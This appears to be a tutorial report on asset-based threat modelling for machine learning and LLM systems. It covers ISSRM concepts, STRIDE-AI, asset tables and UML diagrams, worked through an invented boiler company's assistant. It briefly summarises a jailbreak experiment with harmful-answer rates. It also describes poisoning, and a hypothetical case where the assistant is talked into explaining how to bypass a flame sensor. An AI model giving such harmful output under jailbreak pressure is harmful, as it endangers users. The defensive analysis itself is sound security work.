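# Asset-based threat modelling for machine learning systems: from business assets to security requirements and controls

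## What asset-based threat modelling is and the concepts it uses

Asset-based threat modelling is a method of security analysis that starts from what an organisation values. The analyst lists the information, processes and skills worth protecting, identifies the software, hardware and people that handle them, and then works out how each could be harmed. For a machine learning system, the list might start with the training data and the trained model, and the components would include the interface that receives users' requests. The analyst ties every threat, and every measure against it, to a link between something of value and a component that handles it.

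Threat modelling is broader than the asset-based approach. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system, usually diagrams, to highlight security and privacy concerns. The output is a set of threats that informs later decisions about design, testing and operation. Teams normally deliver more than this set. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, says the deliverables also include diagrams that map threats and countermeasures onto components, a profile of the likely attacker, a list of security bugs, and the system's trust boundaries (the lines where data passes between parties that do not trust each other equally). The thesis is a detailed example of the asset-based approach applied to large language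 models, with 24 threat variants drawn from a review of 45 sources, but Karagjaur tested the result on only one model, Mistral Small 3.1.

### The four questions

Most current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant, refined between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?" An earlier version, in *How To Use This Book*, the opening guide to his textbook, was "What are you building?" Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that he changed it because "building" invites a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to alter, when the team can more easily change the part still under development. Asset-based work has the same problem, since a list of everything an organisation values tends to cover the whole system. A team that takes Shostack's advice would limit each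 round to the assets that the current change affects.

Teams identify threats by asking "What can go wrong?" and choose a response to each by asking "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack lists mitigating, eliminating, accepting and transferring the risk as possible responses, so a response need not be a fix. He treats the repair work as ordinary engineering, outside the threat model, because teams that include it come to see threat modelling as slow and heavy.

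The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that someone had filed the bugs. Shostack now takes it to ask whether the work was effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto group prefers "a good enough job", which suits teams that are just starting. Shostack is concerned that this wording draws attention away from long-term results, such as whether penetration tests find fewer or less severe problems over the years.

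None of this tells a team what to write down. For that, the asset-based approach borrows a fixed vocabulary.

### The ISSRM domain model

The vocabulary comes from the information systems security risk management (ISSRM) domain model, a diagram of security risk management concepts and their relations. *Model-based management of information system security risk* (Mayer, 2009), a doctoral thesis at the University of Namur, defines 14 concepts in three groups. Its definition of an information system includes people and buildings as well as computers, and it covers both accidental and deliberate harm.

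| Group | Concept | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Asset | Anything that has value to the organisation and that it needs to achieve its objectives |
| | Business asset | Information, a process or a skill that has value for the organisation |
| | System asset | A component that supports business assets: hardware, software, a network, a person or a facility |
| | Security criterion | A property that a business asset needs, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability |
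| Risk | Threat agent | A person or natural force that can cause harm, on purpose or by accident |
| | Attack method | The means by which a threat agent carries out a threat |
| | Threat | A threat agent together with the attack method it uses, aimed at one or more system assets |
| | Vulnerability | A weakness of a system asset that a threat can exploit |
| | Event | A threat combined with one or more vulnerabilities |
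| | Impact | The harm that follows when a threat succeeds, including the security criterion it negates |
| | Risk | A threat that exploits one or more vulnerabilities, combined with the impact that results |
| Risk treatment | Risk treatment | The decision to avoid, reduce, transfer or retain a risk |
| | Security requirement | A condition the system must meet so that a risk is reduced |
| | Control | A specific measure that implements a security requirement |

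Mayer calls a system asset an "IS asset"; "system asset" is the newer name. Confidentiality means unauthorised people, entities or processes cannot obtain the information. Integrity means the asset stays accurate and complete, and availability means an authorised party can reach and use it on demand. Some organisations add criteria such as authenticity or accountability when they need them.

In the diagram, security criteria attach only to business assets, and vulnerabilities attach only to system assets. For example, an analyst assigns the confidentiality criterion to the customer records rather than to the database, which is one of the places where their confidentiality could be lost. The analyst therefore has to record which system assets support which business assets. Without those links, the model doesn't show how a weakness in the software could affect the organisation.

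The three groups correspond well to Shostack's first three questions. The treatment options also match, with Shostack's "eliminate" and "accept" corresponding to ISSRM's "avoid" and "retain". His fourth question has no counterpart because none of the 14 concepts covers whether a control works once installed, so a team that uses ISSRM has to add that check itself.

### A customer database, from business asset to control

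Mayer uses an example to show why system assets should include people. An architecture firm protects its client database with good encryption, authentication and redundancy. An attacker then bypasses these protections by persuading an employee to reveal a password. With the missing details added, the example illustrates the whole model.

The business asset is the client records, and the security criterion is their confidentiality. The system assets that support them are the database, the server, the network and the employees who hold accounts. (*An Integrated Conceptual Model for Information System Security Risk Management* (2016), a technical report from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, also uses a database as its example of a system asset.) The threat agent is an outsider who hopes to sell the records. The attack method is social engineering, or deceiving people into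 giving access. The threat agent and the attack method together make up the threat.

The threat targets the database, but the vulnerability is in the employees, who know too little about such tricks. Mayer's model explicitly allows a threat to target one system asset and exploit a weakness in another. An analyst who examined only the database would find it well protected and miss the vulnerability.

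A threat and a vulnerability together form an event, whose impact spreads in stages. An attacker who obtains a password and enters the database harms system assets. The records, which are a business asset, lose their confidentiality, so their security criterion is negated. Clients may then lose confidence in the firm, and a regulator may fine it. The risk is the combination of the threat, the vulnerability and the impact.

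The firm now chooses a treatment for the risk. It could avoid the risk by no longer keeping the records, transfer part of it to an insurer, or retain it and bear any loss. In Mayer's scheme, avoiding or retaining a risk produces no security requirements. If the firm chooses to reduce the risk, it has to state a condition the system must meet.

Mayer quotes a typical security requirement: the database shall give access to customer data only to users authorised by user name and password. This is sensible, but it does not help here because the attacker has a valid user name and password. The mismatch is easier to notice when the requirement is written next to the risk it is meant to reduce than when it appears in a general list of good practices. A better requirement would be that a password alone must never give access to the client records. The control could be a hardware security key that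 employees need at every login. The firm might also require that employees recognise and report requests for their credentials, with regular training as the control. A requirement may need several controls, and the same control may serve several requirements.

Analysts can also use the model to justify dropping a threat. In Mayer's terms, an attack over the network on a system with no network connection is still a threat, but it has no vulnerability to exploit, so it is not part of any event or risk.

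### Where the model came from

Bakhtina and Matulevičius (2021), in *Information Security Analysis in the Passenger-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, write that ISSRM is needed to avoid misunderstanding between security experts who work from different standards. Mayer had documented how bad this misunderstanding was by collecting definitions from risk management standards, security standards, five risk management methods and several research frameworks, and comparing them concept by concept.

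Security methods and standards use the word "threat" in at least four ways. In EBIOS, a method maintained by the French government, a threat includes the vulnerabilities it exploits. In OCTAVE, from Carnegie Mellon University, and CRAMM, a British method, it excludes them. In the international standard ISO/IEC 13335-1, it means what Mayer calls an attack method, and in the European CORAS project it means the threat agent. OCTAVE also uses "security requirement" for what others call a security criterion. Mayer counted more than a dozen names for some concepts, including requirements and controls. A company that applied one method to comply with another standard therefore had to translate between their terms, and could easily record the same weakness twice or leave it out. For his own model, Mayer preferred the most frequent names and those in ISO standards. He coined terms, such as "business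 asset" and "IS asset", only where he found the existing ones inadequate.

Mayer's supervisors were Eric Dubois and Patrick Heymans, and Raimundas Matulevičius collaborated on the research. A student thesis at Namur, *Modelling security during early requirements* (2007), supplied relationships between the model's concepts. Mayer and his three collaborators later co-wrote the book chapter *A Systematic Approach to Define the Domain of Information System Security Risk* (Dubois, Heymans and colleagues, 2010). Matulevičius, Mouratidis and colleagues then used the model to extend Secure Tropos, a language for modelling security requirements. *Domain Model for Information Systems Security Risk Management* (Matulevičius, 2017) presents it in a textbook chapter, together with processes and metrics. *An integrated conceptual model for information system security risk management* (Mayer, Aubert and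 colleagues, 2019) combines it with enterprise architecture, the practice of mapping how an organisation's business and technology fit together.

Eight experts reviewed the original model: three practitioners, three scientists and two specialists in standards. Their comments led Mayer to change names, definitions and the permitted numbers of links, but no concepts. He also used the model in a company that was seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification, where employees without a security background learned it quickly, although its developers were there to guide them. Mayer concedes that eight opinions do not generalise. This is reasonable support for the claim that the vocabulary is coherent and teachable, but not evidence that teams who use it find more threats or choose better controls. Karagjaur's thesis is not an independent trial either, since Matulevičius supervised it.

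Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some security communities still say "threat" when they mean the person behind it. Shostack avoids the argument by asking "What can go wrong?", which people can answer even if they disagree about what a threat is. That probably works better in a meeting, but ISSRM is better suited to a table that connects hundreds of threats to requirements, because each word in the table needs a single meaning.

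### Starting from assets, attackers or software structure

Many teams start from the structure of the software rather than from assets. They draw a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores, the data flows between them and the trust boundaries those flows cross. They then go through the diagram with STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). For the client database, the analyst would ask whether an outsider could pose as an employee in the login flow, and whether someone could alter a record in the data store unnoticed.

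This is thorough about components, but it depends on the analyst knowing what tampering can do. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack discussed a scenario published by Microsoft in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a machine learning system classifies a normal scan as abnormal. He did not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover such an attack without special training. Altering an image counts as tampering, but nothing in that category suggests that a slight alteration could reverse a diagnosis. His diagram of the system did expose a weakness in Microsoft's claim that the attacker needs no special privileges, because someone who has altered a copy of the image needs write permission to put it back into the hospital's image store. But it did little to reveal how the model would respond to the altered image. This is one expert's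 judgement about one example, and analysts have since learned a good deal about such attacks, but the reasoning still holds for any attack the analyst has not met before.

Other teams begin with attackers. They ask who would want to harm the system and how, often using a catalogue such as CAPEC, a public collection of attack patterns. Bakhtina and Matulevičius describe this threat-driven approach as common. It draws on knowledge of real attacks, which asset lists and diagrams don't contain. Teams that start this way tend to overlook harm without an adversary, such as a flood in the server room, and attack techniques that nobody has yet catalogued. They can also spend time on attacks that don't threaten anything the organisation cares about.

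Starting from assets guards against that last fault but has its own limitations. A list of assets shows an analyst what would be harmful to lose, but not how the loss could happen. Mayer acknowledges that his work offers no technique for identifying new kinds of risk and assumes that users will draw on existing catalogues. The team will also identify no threats to anything valuable that it forgets to list. Because an asset is by definition something of value *to the organisation*, the analysis can also miss harm to outsiders. The Shostack + Friends Blog criticised Microsoft's guidance for having little on bias, with the example of software that rates job applicants differently according to how their names sound. An asset-based model records this harm to applicants only if the employer has listed something like fair selection as an asset, and even then confidentiality, integrity and availability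 describe the failure badly.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques, and in practice analysts combine them. For driverless taxis, Bakhtina and Matulevičius identified business assets, such as ride details, and system assets, such as the vehicle's controller, from a diagram of the system's data, then used STRIDE and CAPEC to find threats. STRIDE-AI, which adapts STRIDE to machine learning, also applies the STRIDE checklist to assets. The asset model structures the analysis and shows why threats matter, but analysts need another source for knowledge of attacks.

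### The machine learning terms

Six terms are enough to apply these ideas to machine learning.

*Training* is the process that produces a model. A program repeatedly makes predictions on example data, measures its errors and adjusts the model's *parameters* to reduce the errors. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a neural network, most of them are the weights of the connections between its computing elements.

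*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Many organisations fine-tune a model that another company trained, so they depend on data and decisions they never saw. *Inference* is running the finished model on new input.

A *prompt* is the text that a user or program submits to a large language model. The model answers by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. *Embeddings* are lists of numbers that represent text or other data inside such a system, and items with similar meanings have similar numbers. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text from embeddings, even though they look meaningless to a human reader, so they may need the same protection as the text.

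The ISSRM division between business assets and system assets fits some of these better than others. Training data is a business asset because it is information, and the computers that run the training are system assets. Parameters are harder to classify because they are both valuable information that a thief could copy and the part of the system that computes its outputs.

### The order of work

An asset-based threat model of a machine learning system takes shape in six steps.

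1. The team lists the business assets and decides which security criteria each one needs.
2. It identifies the system assets that handle them and draws both, with their relations, in an asset diagram. Karagjaur uses a class diagram in UML, the standard notation for software design.
3. It searches for threats to each business asset by way of the system assets that support it, with the help of attack catalogues and checklists.
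4. It enters each threat in a table with the system asset attacked, the criterion harmed and the security requirement that follows, and attaches controls to the requirements.
5. It compares the general model with the actual system and removes the threats and controls that do not apply.
6. It scores the remaining risks and chooses between the possible controls.

A team usually goes through the list more than once. For example, the hardware keys that protect the client database need a server to check them. That server is a new system asset with its own weaknesses, so the team returns to the second step.

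## Listing the business assets and setting their security criteria

A team listing its business assets can leave servers, programs and networks for the next step. When an item is hard to place, it helps to imagine replacing it with an identical new one. If a training server burns down, the company can buy another, but it can't buy back a dataset whose only copy was on that server, so the dataset belongs on the list.

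Teaching slides from Khalifa University begin with the question "What is it that you want to protect?" and list training and test data, inference results, parameters and hyperparameters (settings that people choose before training starts). They also list storage and networked machines, which ISSRM puts on a separate list of system assets. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) supports identifying assets before looking for weaknesses, because defenders cannot tell how a vulnerability affects an AI system until they know which components an adversary wants to influence. It applies this reasoning to ordinary software flaws as well as to attacks specific to machine learning.

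The security analyst can't complete the list alone. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), a report from the EU-funded SPATIAL project, adopts a definition in which stakeholders value an asset by the harm its loss would cause over the system's whole life cycle. The analyst therefore has to ask the people whom the loss would affect. A data engineer knows whether the company could collect the data again, a privacy officer knows what the law requires, and support staff know what customers do when they get a bad answer.

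*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, the 2022 journal article on STRIDE-AI, has useful questions for these interviews. The owners of each category of assets explain what an asset is supposed to do and must not do, what has gone wrong with it before, what the customer would experience if it failed, and whether the failure could break regulations.

The interviews also show how finely to divide the list. Two items need separate entries if different people control them or if their loss would have different effects. For example, a company that guards its training set closely but lets many employees edit the validation set should list the two separately. Developers use validation data to decide when to stop training, and the STRIDE-AI article warns that a single altered item may be enough to end training too early.

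### The seven business assets

Karagjaur lists seven business assets for a large language model system. The table applies them to an invented company that sells gas boilers. The company has fine-tuned a published model on its old support tickets to create an assistant that answers customers' questions.

| Business asset | What it covers | At the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Datasets for training, retraining or fine-tuning the model | The old support tickets |
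| Input data | Text, and sometimes images, that users submit for inference | Customers' questions and photographs |
| Model parameters | The weights, and also the layers, their connections and the type of activation function (the formula that shapes a layer's output) | The fine-tuned model's weights and structure |
| Model's operational data | Temporary results that the hardware holds in memory during inference | Intermediate values for the question in progress |
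| Intellectual property | Legal rights, trade secrets, training methods, curated training data and designs | The method for selecting and cleaning tickets |
| Input data embeddings | Numerical representations of text, which the system may store for reuse | Stored embeddings of earlier questions |
| Development process | The continuing work of collecting data and of designing, training, testing, deploying and monitoring the model | The monthly retraining routine |

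Some of these overlap. Curated training data also counts as intellectual property, and the model's design could go under intellectual property or parameters. A team that follows the definitions literally may record the theft of the ticket archive twice and later score it as two risks. It is simpler to list each item once, under the most specific heading, and keep "intellectual property" for things that fit nowhere else.

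None of the seven business assets is a skill, although ISSRM allows skills to be listed. If only one engineer at the boiler company knows how to retrain the model, that knowledge belongs on the list.

### What each loss would mean

Karagjaur states the consequences of losing each business asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Condensed statements for three of the assets follow.

| Business asset | Confidentiality lost | Integrity lost | Availability lost |
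|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Personal data becomes exposed, with possible legal consequences | Poisoned or altered data makes the model less useful and its decisions faulty | Training stops, and the model may become less useful over time |
| Model parameters | Competitors or criminals gain trade secrets and costly knowledge, and can build on or misuse the model | Outputs become inaccurate, biased or harmful | Inference or retraining may halt, along with every system that depends on the model |
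| Input data | Clients' personal data or business secrets leak | Altered or adversarial input produces incorrect or harmful output | Inference cannot run, and clients receive no answer |

A company can use these as first drafts and replace the general terms with its own. For example, "legal consequences" might become a fine from a named regulator. How soon harm would appear also matters. The boiler company's assistant would stop immediately without its parameters but could run for months without the tickets.

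The rows depend on each other. Marchal and colleagues point out that a model learns its behaviour from training data, so some of the information in the data ends up in the model and its predictions. An attacker may therefore recover confidential information in the support tickets from the model's parameters, even if the company keeps the original files encrypted. Damage to the tickets before training could also compromise the integrity of the parameters.

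### Are parameters a business asset?

Karagjaur treats the parameters as a business asset but also makes them a component of the "machine learning model", a system asset. In this scheme, removing the model removes its parameters. That is true of a single installation, but a stolen copy of the weights would survive the deletion of the original. The confidentiality criterion is meant to cover such theft.

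The difficulty mostly disappears if the team lists the weights as a business asset and the running program that loads them as a system asset. Tidjon and Khomh (2022) make a similar distinction in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*. They put models and their parameters at the data level, alongside datasets and access keys, and model services and applications in production at the software level.

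This separation also helps when a company did not train the model itself. If the boiler company rented a model through another firm's API, the parameters would be the other firm's asset, and the boiler company would depend only on the service. Published weights don't need confidentiality because anyone can download them, but their integrity still matters, since a doctored copy could give dangerous advice. If the company fine-tunes them on private tickets, the new weights may need to stay confidential.

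### Why the model has criteria of its own

Karagjaur also describes how losing confidentiality, integrity and availability affects the "machine learning model", although ISSRM applies security criteria only to business assets. One likely reason is that the model is the final target in the thesis, where compromising any business asset leads to a further compromise of the model.

The list already covers most of the content of these extra statements. The confidentiality statement is about stolen parameters and designs, which are listed under parameters and intellectual property. The integrity statement is about altered weights or logic, which the parameters entry largely covers. If a team keeps all these entries, a single theft of weights can appear under three headings.

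The availability statement does add something, because it describes an attacker who overloads or shuts down the environment that runs the model, so that clients and dependent systems can no longer use it. Every file may remain intact, but the company loses the ability to answer questions. ISSRM already covers this loss, because a process can be a business asset. The boiler company could list "answering customers' questions" as a business asset, give it an availability criterion, and record the running model as one of the system assets that support it. The model itself would then need no criteria.

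### The missing output

The model's output is not among the seven assets. Karagjaur shows it in a diagram of the inference process but calls it auxiliary and does not match it to any business asset. The experiment in the thesis nevertheless measured output, by counting the harmful answers the model gave to 100 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules. Of the applicable prompts, 78% produced a harmful answer without the optional safety measure and 70% with it.

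The thesis does not list output as a business asset, so it records jailbreaking as a threat to the confidentiality and integrity of *input* data. This fits poorly because, in an ordinary jailbreak, the prompt reaches the model exactly as its author wrote it and nobody has stolen it. Karagjaur can include the attack only by extending the integrity of input to cover adversarial content.

The thesis does not list output as an asset, but mentions bad output under the integrity of parameters, input data, operational data and embeddings. ISSRM could justify this, because it separates assets from impacts, and a harmful answer could count as the impact of an attack on something else. But one loss is then split across four entries, and no one has to decide how much the accuracy of the answers matters. Harmful answers can also occur when every listed asset is intact. For example, the boiler company's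 assistant could invent a relighting procedure even though nothing has corrupted its data, weights or prompt. This violates no security criterion of a listed asset, so the threat model has no risk to record, although it may be the most dangerous thing the assistant can do.

Leaving the output off the list of business assets also means overlooking its need for confidentiality. An answer may repeat a customer's address or details of a fault, and an eavesdropper could read it without seeing the question.

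A team that uses this list should therefore add output as an eighth business asset. The SPATIAL report, the STRIDE-AI papers and the Khalifa slides all include it, under names such as "output predictions" and "inferences".

### What other asset lists add

Marchal and colleagues group assets by how much they differ from those of ordinary software. External libraries, computing platforms and the query interface are found in both kinds of system. Inputs, outputs and the model itself have counterparts in ordinary software but behave differently. Data sources, training and validation data, and pre-trained models are specific to machine learning. This grouping helps a security team see where its existing protections may be inadequate, but the list mixes business assets with system assets, so the team would have to separate them before using ISSRM.

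Pre-trained models are the most useful addition for companies like the boiler firm. Marchal and colleagues explain that developers struggle to inspect a model for flaws, and that tests cannot prove it behaves correctly on every input. Listing the downloaded model separately prompts someone to ask where it came from. However, Karagjaur lists embeddings and operational data separately, while the SPATIAL list does not.

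*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), published by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), maps assets to the stages of an AI system's life cycle, from defining a business goal through data collection, training and deployment to maintenance. ENISA describes identifying assets as a fundamental step in working out what needs protection and what could go wrong. The life cycle is also useful for checking a finished list, because a team can ask what each stage uses and produces. At the boiler company, asking this about the testing stage would add the set of test questions, which is missing from the list of seven assets and needs protection because someone who tampered with it could make a bad model look safe.

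None of these lists is complete for every system. For example, an assistant that keeps a memory or holds credentials for other programs has assets that are not among the seven entries.

### Three criteria or six?

Confidentiality, integrity and availability need some interpretation before they apply to machine learning. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) defines these and three other properties specifically for models. Each property corresponds to one letter of the STRIDE checklist, so analysts can describe a threat as the violation of a property.

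| Property | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Opposing threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | It is possible to verify that the model generated a given output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or generates | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that an output came from the model | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
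| Availability | The model responds to input with useful output, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit input and receive the corresponding output | Elevation of privilege |

Mauri and Damiani also define confidentiality for training data more exactly. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. Let *F′* be a second model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, where a random entry *r* replaces any one entry *e*. The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* can infer no more about *e* than someone who observes *F′*. Since *F′* was trained without *e*, it can reveal only what the rest of the data suggests. For the boiler company, an outsider who questions the assistant should learn nothing about a customer's ticket that they couldn't have learned if the ticket had been left out of the training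 set.

A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test completely because it has to store the training set in order to give each new item the label of the most similar training item. Most models fall somewhere between passing and failing completely. The definition draws on differential privacy, a mathematical theory that allows a small, measured difference between the two models, which is a more realistic target than no difference.

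The extra properties are useful in some systems. Mauri and Damiani applied their method to a solar energy company that uses machine learning to predict equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign the sensor readings to show where they came from. The company adds labels later, on its own platform, so an attacker could still switch the labels and compromise the integrity of the training data, even though the readings are authentic. A team that used a single "integrity" entry for both properties might see the signatures and conclude that the training data was protected.

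Non-repudiation is useful where people may dispute who or what produced an answer. If a customer claims that the assistant told them to remove a safety valve, the boiler company needs a record that can settle the dispute. Authorisation is less convincing as a separate criterion because, in ISSRM terms, "only authorised parties can submit input" reads more like a security requirement meant to protect confidentiality or availability.

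STRIDE-AI's own tables show that even with a longer list of criteria, a team must still judge which ones apply to each asset. The general table in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* assigns confidentiality, availability and authorisation to model parameters. The 2021 case study groups parameters with hyperparameters and assigns them integrity and non-repudiation, so the two sets do not overlap. The general table also omits confidentiality for labelled training data, despite the careful definition above. A team that copied either table without considering its own system could miss an obvious loss.

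Six properties do not cover harmful output either. Suppose a customer persuades the boiler assistant to explain how to bypass a flame sensor, and the explanation is correct. The output is authentic, unaltered and useful to the customer, who had permission to use the assistant. Every property holds, even though the explanation could lead to someone's death. A confident false answer is not a loss of integrity under STRIDE-AI's definition either, if nobody tampered with anything. It could count as a loss of availability, since the output is not useful, but few people would think to look for it under availability.

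ISSRM permits extra criteria, which can cover these cases. For output, the boiler company could add *safety*, meaning that no answer encourages an action that the company's engineers consider dangerous. It could also define the integrity of an answer to include correctness. In *Beyond STRIDE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that consider only one or two attributes of trustworthy AI, such as security or fairness, and propose a wider set of attributes that do not overlap. Their complaint is reasonable, but each added criterion requires another decision about every asset. With eight assets, three criteria require 24 decisions and six require 48. Most teams would do better to start with confidentiality, integrity and availability for every asset, then add a criterion only where they can name a loss that these three do not describe.

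### Giving each criterion a level of need

Few organisations can protect everything equally, so the team next decides how much each criterion matters. A scale of four levels is enough for most purposes, provided that each level has a written meaning:

- 0: the loss would not matter
- 1: staff could deal with the consequences in their normal work
- 2: the loss would harm customers, break the law or cost a lot of money, but the company would recover
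- 3: someone could suffer serious injury, or the company might not survive

People should rate the loss as if it had already happened, ignoring its likelihood and any existing protections, which belong in the later risk assessment. They should rate the worst realistic consequence rather than an average. Part of the boiler company's result might be as follows.

| Business asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Safety | Main reasons |
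|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | They contain names and addresses, and altered repair advice could injure someone |
| Published parameters, before fine-tuning | 0 | 3 | 0 | – | Anyone can download them, but a doctored copy could lead to dangerous advice |
| Fine-tuned parameters | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | They may reveal parts of the tickets |
| Answers to customers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | They may repeat personal details, and customers act on them; if the assistant is down, customers can telephone |

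The levels depend on one another. Anything the company makes from data inherits the data's need for confidentiality. The tickets are at level 2 for confidentiality, so the fine-tuned parameters should be too, unless tests show that attackers can extract little from them. The same applies to embeddings of private text. Integrity requirements pass from the output back to its sources. Because wrong answers could injure someone, the parameters and tickets that shape those answers need level 3 for integrity, as the answers do.

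People will rate the same asset differently. An engineer might give the tickets 1 for confidentiality because they look dull, while the privacy officer gives them 2. The written meanings of the levels help settle such disagreements, and the reason for each rating should stay in the table so that a later reader can challenge it. Until the two agree, the higher level is safer.

The team can later use these levels as minimums when it scores the damage a threat could do. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* similarly recommends linking the severity of an asset's failure to the severity of the threats that could cause it, so that the two assessments stay consistent. For example, if the integrity of answers is at level 3, a threat that corrupts them should not receive a low damage score just because the attack looks simple.

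## Drawing the asset diagram in UML

The boiler company has rated the integrity of its support tickets at level 3. An asset diagram shows which programs and machines could alter a ticket, which the rating does not. Its boxes are the system assets, its lines are the relations between them, and each business asset appears beside a line where the system handles it. Karagjaur draws the diagram as a class diagram in Unified Modeling Language (UML).

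### The notation

A class is a type of thing, and UML represents it as a box with up to three compartments. The top compartment holds the name. The middle one lists attributes, which are facts that can vary between members of the class or change over time. The bottom one lists methods, the things that members of the class can do, and their names end in brackets. The interface through which users reach the model has one attribute and two methods in Karagjaur's diagram:

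```
+---------------------+
| ML system input/API |
+---------------------+
| Input data status   |
+---------------------+
| receiveInputData()  |
| submitInputData()   |
+---------------------+
```

An *enumeration* is a box that lists the only values an attribute may take. Here, the input data status can be "Received" or "Query".

An *association* is a line between two classes whose members are related. The symbol at each end gives the *multiplicity*, or how many members of the class next to it can be linked to one member of the other class: "1" means exactly one, "*" means any number, including none, and "1..*" means at least one. In the drawing below, one model can have many interfaces, but each interface serves exactly one model.

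```
+---------------------+ *              1 +------------------------+
| ML system input/API |------------------| Machine learning model |
+---------------------+        :         +------------------------+
                               :
                         +------------+
                         | Input data |
                         +------------+
```

The dotted line joins a third box, called an association class, to the association. This class holds information that belongs to the link rather than to either end, such as a salary, which depends on both the employee and the employer. In an asset diagram, the business assets are the association classes.

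*Composition* is a stronger relation between a whole and its parts, drawn with a filled diamond at the whole's end of the line. The parts belong to the whole, and deleting the whole deletes them too.

### The seven system assets

Karagjaur's diagram has seven system assets. The table leaves out a few of their methods.

| System asset | What it covers | Main methods | At the boiler company |
|---|---|---|---|
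| Machine learning model | The software that training produces and that turns input into output | None; it has an attribute for its stage of development | The fine-tuned assistant |
| ML system input/API | The interface where users or other programs submit input and receive results; it may also check identities and filter input | `receiveInputData()`, `submitInputData()` | The chat window and the web service behind it |
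| Processing hardware | The physical or virtual machines that run the model | `executeMachineLearningModelOperations()`, `storeOperationalData()` | A rented server with graphics processors |
| Enabling software components | Frameworks, libraries and runtime environments for building, training and running the model | `createMLModel()`, `deployMLModel()`, `processQueryInputData()` | PyTorch and the program that splits text into tokens |
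| Supporting IT infrastructure | Other servers, networks, databases and cloud services | `storeMLEmbeddings()` | The database of stored embeddings |
| Machine learning training system | The procedures, hardware and software for training, retraining and fine-tuning | `collectTrainingData()`, `trainMachineLearningModel()`, `testAndRefineMLModel()`, `continuouslyTuneModel()` | The monthly retraining job and its server |
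| ML processing system | The whole installation that operates the deployed model | None | Everything that runs the live assistant |

The ML processing system contains the processing hardware, the enabling software and the supporting infrastructure. Karagjaur also describes the input interface as part of the enabling software, so a flaw in the chat window's code could go under either heading. A team should put it under the input interface, which is the narrower one.

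None of the seven is a person, although employees are system assets in ISSRM. The boiler company should add at least the engineers who can start a retraining run and the staff who write the tickets.

### Building the diagram

The diagram grows outwards from the model.

1. Draw the machine learning model in the centre.
2. Join the model parameters and the intellectual property to it by composition. A model has one or more sets of parameters (1..*). Karagjaur writes "1*" for intellectual property, which is not a UML multiplicity; 1..* would suit a company with several trade secrets.
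3. Add the input interface and an association to the model, and attach the input data to that association.
4. Do the same for the hardware, the enabling software, the infrastructure and the training system, each with its own business asset.
5. Draw the ML processing system and join it by composition to the three assets it contains.
6. Add the two enumerations, which list the possible states of the input data and the model.

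Steps 3 and 4 produce five associations, each with the model at one end:

| System asset linked to the model | Number per model | Business asset on the link |
|---|---|---|
| ML system input/API | * | Input data |
| Processing hardware | * | Model's operational data |
| Enabling software components | * | Development process |
| Supporting IT infrastructure | * | Input data embeddings |
| Machine learning training system | * | Training data |

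The diagram places the support tickets on the line between the training system and the model. An analyst who wants to know how the tickets could lose their integrity can start with those two boxes. Someone who plans to replace the retraining server can follow the same line to find out which business asset the change affects. A plain list could include both "support tickets" and "retraining server" without showing that they are connected.

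Karagjaur lets an association stand for either the transfer of a business asset or an operation on it. Input data, for example, is transferred from the interface to the model, whereas the development process is an activity and is not transferred. A short label on each line, such as "sends" or "trains with", shows which meaning applies.

A more serious limitation is that each business asset appears on only one link. Customers' questions also pass through the memory of the processing hardware, and Karagjaur's threat tables include attacks on input data through that hardware. The tables also list attacks on training data through the input interface, because a model can reveal traces of what it learned. A team that searched only the two boxes beside each business asset would miss these attacks. It is safer to trace each asset from its creation to its deletion and attach it to every link where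 it appears. For the tickets, this would add the support desk's database and its backups, which hold the tickets long before training begins.

The multiplicities and diamonds also need checking against the real system. The "1" beside the model means that models don't share any interface, library or server. If the boiler company runs a second model to screen customers' messages, both models probably depend on the same libraries, so one corrupted library would affect both. The diagram can show this only if the "1" becomes "1..*". The diamonds, which represent composition, cause a similar problem with rented equipment. Karagjaur justifies them on the grounds that the model cannot run without the three components, but a cloud provider's server still exists after the boiler company cancels the assistant, perhaps with customers' data on its disks. A plain association fits that case better and prompts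 someone to ask who wipes the disks.

### The two state diagrams

A state diagram shows the conditions one thing passes through, with arrows for the changes between them. Karagjaur draws one for the input data and one for the model.

Input data has only two states. It is "Received" when it arrives at the interface. The enabling software then runs `processQueryInputData()`, which may clean and filter the text and split it into tokens. This turns the data into a "Query", which is ready for the model. The team can use these states to test the rule that the model must never accept data that is still "Received". If an old test address at the boiler company sends text straight to the model, that breaks the rule because the text bypasses the filter.

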